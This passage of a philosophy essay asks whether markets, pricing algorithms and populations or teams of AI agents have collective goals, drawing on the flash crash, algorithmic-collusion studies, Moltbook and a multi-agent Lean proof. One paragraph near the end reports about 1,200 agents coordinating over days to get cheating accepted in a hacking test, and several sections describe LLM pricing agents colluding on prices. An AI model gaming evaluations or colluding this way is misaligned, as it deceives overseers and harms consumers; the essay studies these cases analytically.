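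Attributing a desire to the market adds as little to prediction as it did with the traffic jam. Every contract sold that afternoon was also bought, so the market as a whole sold nothing, and the most sensible desire to attribute to it is a desire for lower prices. At 2:44, an observer who attributed that desire would have correctly predicted a lower price at 2:45, but so would an observer who merely expected the fall to continue.

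A feedback loop is a better rival description. The fund's program sold more when volume rose. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume. They traded 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, although their holdings grew by only 200. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume required the program to sell about 2,400 more. Unlike the desire for lower prices, the loop explains why the selling sped up and why it mattered that the program ignored the price.

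Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, from over 15,000 accounts. They identified the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes of the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, far more than the high-frequency traders were willing to hold.

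The high-frequency traders' habits hardly changed as prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how these traders' holdings moved with the price from second to second, and found no significant difference between the fall and the previous three days. A slower group of intermediaries behaved differently during the fall. So a single description of the fastest traders' habits fits four days, most of them uneventful, while "the market wanted to sell" fits a few minutes of one afternoon. But the records include only completed trades, so they can't show whether the fast traders were also withdrawing unaccepted offers.

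### Five seconds without trading

The pause was automatic. The exchange's computer stops trading in the E-mini when waiting orders would otherwise push the price outside an allowed range, which was 6 index points in either direction. For five seconds, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades occur. The computer then sets a starting price by auction, as it does every morning.

The interruption comes close to an intervention test, and the price rose after it. If the market had been pursuing lower prices, we would expect it to have continued doing so, perhaps by another route, as a honeybee swarm resumes its search when someone spoils its chosen box.

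The fund's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in roughly six minutes, while the price was rising. The interruption therefore distinguishes the seller, which completed its sale, from the market, which did not resume falling. A program that follows one simple rule is a poor candidate for having beliefs, and it makes more sense to attribute the goal to the fund, which wanted protection against a fall in its shares.

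The same figures show that the feedback loop does not fully explain the price movements. The program sold faster after the pause than before it, yet the price rose because more people were willing to buy. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter and revise orders. CME had an interest in saying that its safeguard worked, but the regulators' staff also report that buying interest increased during the five-second pause.

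Someone could still say the market changed its mind, but they would be choosing which desire to attribute to it after seeing the outcome, as with the lectern.

We can't infer from one crash how markets usually respond to a pause. Steep falls trigger the safeguard, but they may be about to end anyway, and we can't observe what would have happened that afternoon without the pause. The pause also changed several things at once, since it gave traders time to think and replaced continuous trading with an auction. The recovery is good evidence against a lasting aim of lower prices on that day, but weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery. It is no evidence about markets with other supposed goals, so Pettit's view that markets are agents only figuratively needs other support.

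People have argued ever since about who was responsible, and the candidates have been participants in the market. Press reports identified the fund company as Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company replied that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the E-mini that day and that it had not intended to disrupt the market. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. The argument is about what the fund, some fast traders and Sarao were each trying to do, and people can settle it without deciding what the market was trying to do.

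### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Some trading programs form a more stable pattern than the crash did. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a program that chose among 15 prices. Each unit costs the sellers 1. Both would charge about 1.47 if each cared only about the present round, and about 1.93 if they acted as a monopoly.

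The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much profit it will eventually make if it charges a certain price after seeing both sellers' last prices. There are 225 possible pairs of last prices and 15 prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q available next)

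Here α is how quickly the program learns and δ is how much weight it gives future profit. Calvano and colleagues set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.95 in their main experiment. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. They send each other no messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

The programs typically take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. By then they charge prices well above 1.47, usually a little below the monopoly price, and earn about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The high prices nearly disappear when a program has no record of the last round. They also shrink when the programs give little weight to future profits. With δ at 0.35, the programs earn only 16 per cent of the extra profit, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. We would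 expect this if the programs keep prices high because each would lose later profits by undercutting the other.

### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone could mean only that the programs had not learned that they could earn more by charging less. To test this, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. In each one, they waited until the pair's behavior had stabilized, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both programs set prices freely again.

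Suppose both programs have been charging 1.78. If one is forced to cut its price, the other lowers its own by about 13 per cent on average, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climb back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut first earns less than if it had kept its price, typically by 3 or 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

The two programs pass a test that the falling market failed, because they restore their pattern when someone disturbs it. In 92 per cent of sessions, they eventually returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible pairs of prices, including pairs that neither program would normally choose.

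A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so Calvano and colleagues looked for further evidence that the programs punish price cuts. They found some when the forced cut was small. If one program has to lower its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs charge about 1.55 in the next round, far below the forced price. The researchers argue that this makes sense as a punishment but not as a mechanical return to rest. The argument is suggestive, although drivers on a ring road also amplify small disturbances without punishing anybody. It is stronger when combined with the finding that undercutting is almost never profitable.

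### Is it really a punishment?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute this interpretation. They analyse a version with only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, where they can work out what each possible strategy does. In their simulations the programs did not systematically learn to collude, and many of the high prices came from strategies with no scheme of reward and punishment. They also show that these strategies can produce the same pattern of prices after a forced cut. The cut shows how two programs respond along one sequence of prices, and strategies that agree along that sequence may differ everywhere else.

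Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, raised one program's price instead of lowering it, and a price war again followed. They also found programs that settled on outcomes worse for both than ordinary competition and still penalised any departure from them. In a separate paper, Lambin attributes the high prices to both programs learning at the same time, and calls the apparent punishments spurious.

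These results matter whether or not economists would call the behavior collusion. Suppose we attribute to the pair a desire for high joint profit. When both sellers charge 1.78, a small increase by either raises their combined profit, because 1.78 is below the monopoly price. A pair with that desire should leave the increase alone or follow it. If the pair starts a price war, or stays in a situation that is bad for both sellers, attributing the desire gives the wrong prediction. We do better by predicting that the pair will return to whatever it was doing before, but that prediction describes a stable pattern and needs no desire.

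A simple strategy that programs learned in another simulation can produce such a pattern. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful programs learned to "win-stay lose-shift", repeating a choice that had gone well and changing one that had gone badly. With two prices, this means charging the high price if both programs charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. The table applies this rule to den Boer and colleagues' market, with profits calculated from their demand formula.

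| Round | Seller A | Seller B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 2 | low (forced) | high | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| 3 | low | low | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 4 | high | high | 0.338 | 0.338 |

Seller A gains 0.030 in round 2 and loses 0.115 in round 3, so undercutting doesn't pay. One short rule in each program produces both the price war and the return to the higher price. If a third, still higher price were available and one seller tried it, the same rule would also start a price war, because the sellers' prices would differ. That may not be what happened in Epivent and Lambin's simulations, but it shows that a rule can deter undercutting and also start a price war over an increase that would benefit both sellers.

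### What a single owner would do

Suppose one person owned both businesses and wanted to maximise their combined profit. If an employee mistakenly set A's price too low for one round, the owner would restore it in the next. In the table, restoring the price would earn 0.675 in round 3, whereas the price war earns 0.446, so she would have no reason to start one.

The punishment is therefore hard to use as evidence for a group agent. We can explain it if each program is trying to make money for itself, because a program that never punished price cuts would encourage more of them. In the table, A would earn 0.706 over rounds 2 and 3 by cutting its price if B did not punish the cut, more than the 0.675 it would earn by keeping its price high. A single decision-maker who controlled both prices would have no such incentive.

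Groups sometimes accept a loss to discipline their members. A company may suspend its best salesman for undercutting a colleague, even though it loses sales while he is away. So the price war doesn't prove that the pair isn't an agent. But because the company has rules and managers, we can predict the suspension from the company's position, even when some of its staff disagree with that position. The two programs have nothing comparable, so we predict the war from how each program responds to the last two prices.

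Calvano and colleagues' other experiments allow a fairer comparison of the two descriptions. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, an owner of both would have sold more of the product that was cheaper to make, and less of the other, than competing sellers would. The programs instead shared the gains in a way that favoured the high-cost seller. The ratio of its profit to what it would have earned under competition was 1.44 times the other seller's, and the average gain fell from 85 to 71 per cent. Adding sellers also reduced the gain, to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four, whereas an owner of all the shops could charge monopoly prices however many there were.

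Attributing a desire for joint profit to the programs is still better than assuming that they will compete. Someone who knew only that two such programs were about to start learning in a new market could use the attribution to predict high prices. But the generalisation that programs of this kind usually end up with most of the monopoly profit gives the same prediction, and it also allows for profits below the full monopoly level. The group's supposed desire therefore adds little for an interpretivist who requires an attribution to improve on the best rival description.

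A pair of pricing programs also does poorly on Pettit's requirement of internal robustness, because its goal may not survive changes to the programs. How a pair coordinates varies so much between sessions that Calvano and colleagues study the strategies two at a time. If we paired programs from two different sessions, nothing in their training would guarantee that they agreed on a price or on how to return to one. Ford, by contrast, can replace a director and keep its plan because the new director can find out what the plan is. Den Boer and colleagues also cite research in which the programs worked out what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged. With this small improvement in learning, prices became competitive and the goal disappeared.

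It is harder to say whether the strategies are in equilibrium. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, they were in equilibrium in about half the sessions, at least at the prices the programs actually reached. In the rest they came close, and on average a program could have earned only about 0.2 per cent more by changing its strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* uses a more demanding test than a one-round price cut and reports a different result. It keeps one program's strategy fixed and lets the other program learn again. If the fixed strategy isn't competitive, the retrained program learns to exploit it, usually through a series of moves more complicated than a single price cut. The two results come from different set-ups, so they needn't conflict, but in the second case the high prices last only as long as neither program is retrained.

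Even a perfect equilibrium wouldn't make the pair of pricing programs an agent, just as it didn't for Jørgensen and colleagues' two mice. Equilibrium explains why each program keeps to its own strategy, given the other's. The redundancy problem remains, because we have yet to find anything we can predict from the pair's goal that we can't predict from the two strategies.

### Speculators and language models

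Later research has moved from shops to stock markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate speculators who have private information about what an asset is worth. A speculator who trades heavily on this information moves the price and so reveals some of it. They can all keep more of their advantage by trading cautiously, but each is tempted to trade a little more than the others. Dou and colleagues find that learning programs nevertheless sustain higher profits than competition would allow, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

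Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In one, the programs use price-trigger strategies. When the price suggests that one of them has traded too aggressively, the others trade aggressively too, which makes the original move unprofitable. In the other, the programs share a bias in how they learn. For example, a program that loses money on a large trade through bad luck may rarely try one again. If its rivals learn the same way, they may all come to trade cautiously, even though none is deterring the others. An earlier version of the paper attributes the effect on markets to both "artificial intelligence and stupidity".

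An observer might not be able to tell from profits alone whether programs are using trigger strategies or merely share a bias, but an intervention could distinguish the two. If someone forced one speculator to trade heavily for a while, programs with trigger strategies would retaliate and later return to trading cautiously. Programs that shared only a bias would not retaliate. Attributing a common goal to the biased programs would be a mistake, since each makes the same error separately, and a program that corrected its own error could take advantage of the rest. Dou and colleagues find that the trigger strategies appear only under limited conditions, while the shared bias persists even when prices reflect information well. A market with unusually high profits may therefore contain no collective strategy, even if its traders look coordinated.

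An interpretivist can't rule out intent just because nobody programmed the speculators to collude, since on this view intending something consists in being predictable in a certain way. But the candidates for having that intention are again the individual programs. A program with a trigger strategy may be worth interpreting as trying to protect its future profits. Adding that the speculators jointly intend to exploit other traders doesn't help us predict when the retaliation will begin or how long it will last.

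Even if Q-learning is too slow for a real business, that is no longer a reason to dismiss learned collusion, because pricing programs can also be built on language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, whereas a language model is already trained and takes instructions in ordinary language. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first experiments on whether pricing agents built on language models would collude without anyone asking them to. The agents reached prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

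Fish and colleagues trace the high prices partly to the agents' concern about starting a price war. The intentional stance applies more naturally to these agents than to a table of 3,375 numbers, because a language model can respond to a new competitor, a change in costs or a letter from a regulator without learning everything again. If we know that an agent wants long-run profit and expects its rival to retaliate, we can predict that it will hesitate to cut its price, and we can predict the same of the rival. Together, these predictions account for the high prices without attributing a belief or a goal to the pair.

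## AI agents on shared platforms: common behaviour without a common plan

Two pricing agents can keep prices high because each responds to the other. When thousands of AI agents share a website, they may behave alike without responding to one another, because many are copies of the same language model or have similar instructions from their owners. So before asking whether such a population has a goal, we have to find out whether its members influence one another.

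### A website for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that over 150,000 agents registered within three days. They seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and appeared to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity".

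The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran them. The agents' software wakes them at set intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. To estimate how often people were prompting their agents, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap for each of 9,838 agents. Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest unclassified. None of the six most widely discussed phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

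Irregular posting is imperfect evidence of human prompting, since an unreliable server could also cause it. Li found further evidence in a 44-hour shutdown that followed a security breach, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, far above the usual share. This suggests that the irregular agents had attentive owners, but not that those owners dictated the posts.

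Even an agent that posts on a schedule follows a person's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out their agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If many owners write similar files, their agents will sound alike even if they have never read one another's posts.

The agents did not converse much. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that autonomous agents returned one another's comments far less often than people on social networks do. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the site with random networks in which each agent has as many connections as it has on the site. Moltbook had fewer connected groups of three, of nearly every kind, than the random networks.

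Researchers disagree about how much the agents adapted to one another. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes a study in which upvotes and comments had no measurable effect on the agents' later behaviour. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, such as a few members producing much of the activity. But human communities show these regularities even when their members have no common aim.

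*Agents in the Wild* takes the agents' religion and government more seriously, and reports that both developed within three to five days. It also found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. Someone who attributed the manifestos' hostility towards people to the whole population would have badly mispredicted most of its posts.

### The same answer from separate rooms

Suppose we run 1,000 copies of one model separately and ask each to pick a letter from A to J. Listing their answers takes about 3,320 bits. If 90 per cent pick A and the rest spread evenly over the other letters, a code that uses this pattern needs only about 790. One description then compresses the behaviour of the whole population, even though the copies have had no contact with each other.

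Such agreement can look like cooperation. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of a model tend to do well in games that reward them for choosing the same thing, because they reason in the same way. In games that reward different choices, this similarity hurts them, as when two people meeting in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related failure: models relied on shared conventions that didn't exist. Smaller models did this more often when they reasoned for longer.

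Researchers can separate the effects of common training from those of interaction by testing identical agents with and without interaction. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes, which each agent's prompt presented as its own. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned any other agent. The two succeeded jointly only when the notes were in fact shared. Common training can't explain this success, because it couldn't have given either agent the half it lacked.

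When researchers have only records of a finished interaction, they can shuffle those records, for example by swapping agents' moves within each round. A pattern that remains after the shuffling doesn't depend on which agent made which move.

### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents would agree on a name for something without anyone choosing it for them. In the main experiment, they repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions, but it was not told in its prompt that it belonged to a population or that its partner kept changing.

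At first, most pairs failed to match. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Flint Ashery and colleagues checked for common preferences by looking at what isolated agents chose before they had any memories. When the choices included the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly picked A, so the populations always settled on A. Common training is enough to explain this result. When the choices were ten letters that did not include A, two of the models had no detectable initial preference, but their populations still reached agreement, and settled on some letters more often than others.

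They traced this collective bias in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. In its first interaction, a copy of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After one interaction, it nearly always kept its letter if it had matched and switched if it hadn't. A preference for M appeared after two failures. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. As this preference led more agents to use M, M succeeded more often.

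The bias is collective in the sense that we can't see it in an agent without memories. But it doesn't exist only at the group level, because we can detect it in a single agent by giving it different memories and recording its answers.

### Did the agents already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be reproducing the known result of such experiments from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy.

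Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in a *Reply* that this knowledge would not produce agreement across a population. If every pair stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters. They also asked models whether the game involved one other player or many, and the models always answered one. The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a memorised script for reaching a convention. But common training still has an influence, because it also shapes how each copy responds to its memories.

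*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows how easy it is to misread these experiments. Twelve smaller models played a similar game, but every agent saw the ten names in the same order. In five of the populations with full records, the first twenty pairs all matched on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were not negotiating.

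When each agent had its own random ordering, those five populations took between 75 and 129 interactions to reach agreement, instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. The common ordering had therefore hidden some real adjustment between agents. But they still agreed much faster than in the standard mathematical model of the game, because the copies also tended to prefer the same name wherever it appeared in the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided the problem of list order by shuffling the letters for every agent at every interaction.

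Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, isolate the effect of interaction in another way. They started with each model's probability of choosing each of two words after every possible set of memories. They used these probabilities to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, varying only who met whom. When the words were "she" and "he", populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" if any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, 95 per cent of the populations settled on "he".

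In another case, a population of agents failed to agree when any agent could meet any other, but agreed when agents kept meeting the same few neighbours. As a control, the researchers rewired the network before every interaction, so that agents had the same number of contacts but no lasting neighbours. They found that the agreement depended on the correlations that build up between lasting neighbours. The agents' habits were the same throughout, so common training can't be the whole explanation.

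### Guessing a number together

When agents give matching answers, it is hard to tell whether they are adjusting to one another or are copies that merely think alike, so it helps to study a task in which matching fails. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) put agents in groups of ten and asked each to guess a number from 0 to 50 so that the guesses would add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

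Suppose the target is 127 and ten identical agents all start in the middle of the range, with 25. The total is 250, which is too high. If they all go down to 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if they all try 13, it is 130. When all ten choose the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten, so they will keep missing 127 until some of them choose differently.

Riedl measured coordination with mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that knowing one thing provides about another. One of the measures is

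S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of the information each member's guess provides separately.

A positive S is a sign of synergy, which is information available only from several parts together. If you toss two coins, for example, you learn nothing about whether they match by seeing only one. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts, by contrast, provide only redundant information, because each repeats what the others already show.

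Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, they also received personas, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. One agent in the third condition wrote that, if others guessed high, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

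Riedl compared the results with shuffled records, and with simulated agents that each halved the range mechanically, ignoring the others. On the main version of the measure, all three sets of groups scored above the shuffled records. This evidence depends on pooling the groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of them passed individually at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce. In a stricter test of synergy between pairs, which removed whatever the mechanical agents would have done, only the groups told to think about others passed. With a different correction for trends over time, only the other two sets passed.

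The instruction to think about others probably did change how the agents behaved together, since other measures also supported this, but it did not significantly change how often the groups found the number. A positive S also does not solve the redundancy problem. The group's error is the sum of the guesses minus the target, so anyone who has all ten guesses and the target can calculate it. S compares the group with its members taken one at a time, but a critic of group agents can consider all the members together.

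### Conventions, biases and goals

A population has a shared convention if its members all use one of several equally good options and expect others to do the same, as drivers do when they keep to the left. It has a collective bias if it tends to settle on one option more than another even though new members start with no preference. It has a collective goal if it adjusts what it does to bring about some outcome. The naming experiments found conventions and collective biases, but not collective goals. Like teams with an assigned task, Riedl's agents had a common goal, but only because the prompt told each of them to help the group reach the number.

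Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments with committed minorities count against the suggestion that the naming populations wanted everyone to agree. Once a population had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other. If there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched to their letter; otherwise, the population stayed divided. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

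Suppose that a tenth of each agent's partners always play Q and the rest play M. An agent that plays M scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 points on average. One that plays Q scores −35, so no agent has a reason to switch alone. But if all the M-players switched to Q, every pair would match and each agent would score 100. A single decision-maker who wanted agreement, and had learned that the minority would never switch, would move all the M-players to Q. The majority stays with M, as we would expect if each agent does what has recently worked for it.

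Supposing that the population wants to keep its letter works no better, because some Llama 3.1 populations gave up the weaker letter even when no committed agents were present.

Passaro and colleagues found that the size of the minority needed also depends on its position in the network. In the network where the number of contacts varied most between agents, the median minority needed was 3 per cent when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest. We can predict these differences from the agents' habits and the network, but not from anything the population supposedly wants.

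### Which requirements exclude these populations?

Compression excludes these groups only if we choose the right rival description. "They all want to say A" is much shorter than a list of every agent's behaviour, but "copies of this model usually say A" is just as short and predicts the same answers, including those of copies that have never met. For a naming population, the right rival describes one copy's habits and who meets whom, which are the two things Passaro and colleagues' simulations relied on.

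Rationality is a less decisive test. Like the crowd in the park, a population that uses one letter has no other commitments to contradict. But it can settle a disagreement, which the crowd can't, since it starts with many letters and ends with one. A more demanding standard would require it to correct inconsistencies between its conventions. For example, if agents had come to give distances in miles in one kind of message and kilometres in another, they would have to change one of these conventions when someone pointed this out. These experiments didn't test anything like that. Most comments on Moltbook received no reply, so there is little reason to expect the population there to reconcile what its members post.

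Testing only whether behaviour survives the loss of members can favour populations whose members have nothing to do with one another. If we delete half of the 1,000 copies in separate rooms, the other half will go on picking A, and if we replace a copy with a new one, it will probably pick A too. Riedl and Rosas note that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy is fragile because losing one part may destroy it. An interpretivist therefore has to run the isolated control before testing for robustness.

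Most of these experiments used models much weaker than those available in late 2026. Agents without a director can sometimes form a common plan. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated multi-day efforts to get cheating accepted in a test of hacking ability. Isolated copies might all have tried to cheat, but could not have built on one another's work. Attributing a common aim to these agents therefore predicts more than it did for the naming populations, though a critic can still say the aim belonged to each agent separately.

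## Directed teams of AI agents: is there an agent besides the members and the director?

When someone gives a group of AI agents a job, we can read their common goal in their instructions instead of inferring it from their behaviour. The agents may divide the work, correct one another and finish something that no single agent could have done in the same time. The hard question for an interpretivist is whether the goal belongs only to whoever set the job and the agents who do it, or also to the team.

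### From a task to a proof

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians have long wanted a version that a computer can check step by step. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first complete one. Dozens of Claude agents had written it in 11 days that August, in a programming language called Lean, and it is 13 million lines long.

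A larger team then did the job again with less help (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Researchers gave 1,000 copies of one model a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also provided a one-sentence sketch of the usual route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas from the August proof. One agent, the lead, had to split up the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were helpers, instructed to expect work from the lead and to ask it about anything unclear.

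Each agent worked on its own virtual machine with its own copy of the files. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. When an agent proved something, it submitted the proof to the common copy of the project, where a grader checked it. Nobody steered the team during the run, although the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. The team finished in 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

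The August team's human director was the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, but they sometimes commented on priorities. For example, Peng told the agents to get a theorem of Barry Mazur's done soon.

The August agents used Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and others at Columbia University, to keep track of their work. DAPLab (2026), Peng's laboratory there, describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on.

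### How much did people guide the enzyme search?

It is less clear who directed another of Anthropic's teams. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It is laid out like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". People did all the laboratory work.

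Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that the agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result essentially the same as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

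The team had also shared its research with Claude, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

Whether the team was an agent depends partly on how much guidance the scientists gave it, but not on whether the discovery was new, since a team can look for something that another laboratory has already found. If the scientists told the agents which enzymes to examine, we can predict most of the search from what the scientists wanted. If they asked only for something unusual, the agents must have chosen the target, and we need to know more about the agents to predict where they would look. A full record of the instructions would help settle this. Without one, the Fermat project is better evidence about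 what a team can do on its own.

### What does the team's goal add to its instructions?

If we attribute to the Fermat team a desire to prove the theorem, we can predict that millions of lines of code will eventually fit together into a proof. This is an enormous compression, but we can make the same prediction from the task statement, which is just as short. Attributing the desire therefore seems to add nothing, as with the traffic jam.

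The comparison isn't quite fair, because we can predict the result from the task statement only if we assume that the agents understand it and will try to carry it out. So the task statement isn't a non-intentional alternative to the team's goal, whereas "heavy furniture stays where it is" let us predict the lectern's behavior without attributing a desire to it. We still have to decide whether to attribute the goal only to each agent or to the team as well.

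We can also predict less from the task statement than it seems. Anthropic's first attempts at the theorem had the same goal and failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me. To predict which attempt would work, we would have needed to know how the agents kept their shared records as well as what they were trying to prove.

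Those records also help us predict the path to the result. If 60 statements could be proved in any order, specifying one order would take log₂(60!), or about 272 bits. Knowing that the goal is to prove them all gives us none of those bits, but a shared plan gives us many of them, because it shows which statements depend on which others and who is working on what.

A critic might answer that such a plan is just a list of jobs, and that we can predict what the agents do from the simple rule "agents take the next job that is ready", without attributing a goal to the team. But the rule is enough only until the list turns out to be wrong. At 10.10 in the morning on the ninth day in August, the agents discovered that a statement in one branch of the proof was false as written. They corrected it and had finished the whole branch by 12.54. Someone could have predicted this repair from knowing what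 the branch was for, but not from the rule alone.

We could have made the same prediction by assuming that each agent wanted the project to succeed, as its instructions specified. The redundancy problem is particularly severe when a team is given a goal by giving that goal to every member, because the members' goals are then likely to support any good prediction that the team's goal supports.

### Who keeps the team consistent?

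Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. As long as its axioms are consistent, the team can't prove two theorems that contradict each other. On this subject the team is more consistent than List and Pettit's hiring committee could expect to be, but we can predict that from the software. Similarly, a company's books will balance even if its accountants are confused, as long as its accounting program rejects entries that don't balance.

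The agents had to catch other mistakes themselves. Prove2Me checked each proof separately and assumed that the smaller statements the proof relied on were true. A proof could pass even if one of those statements was false, and that branch would then need a proof that nobody could give. To avoid this, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before anyone had relied on the lemma, by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

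The team had accepted a claim, and it withdrew the claim after one of its members found evidence against it. No rule in the software required the team to do so. An interpretivist can treat this as the kind of self-correction that a group agent needs.

In other respects the August team behaved less like one mathematician. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. Someone working alone would have proved the lemma once and reused it. We can predict the repetition from the fact that each agent proved its own piece in isolation.

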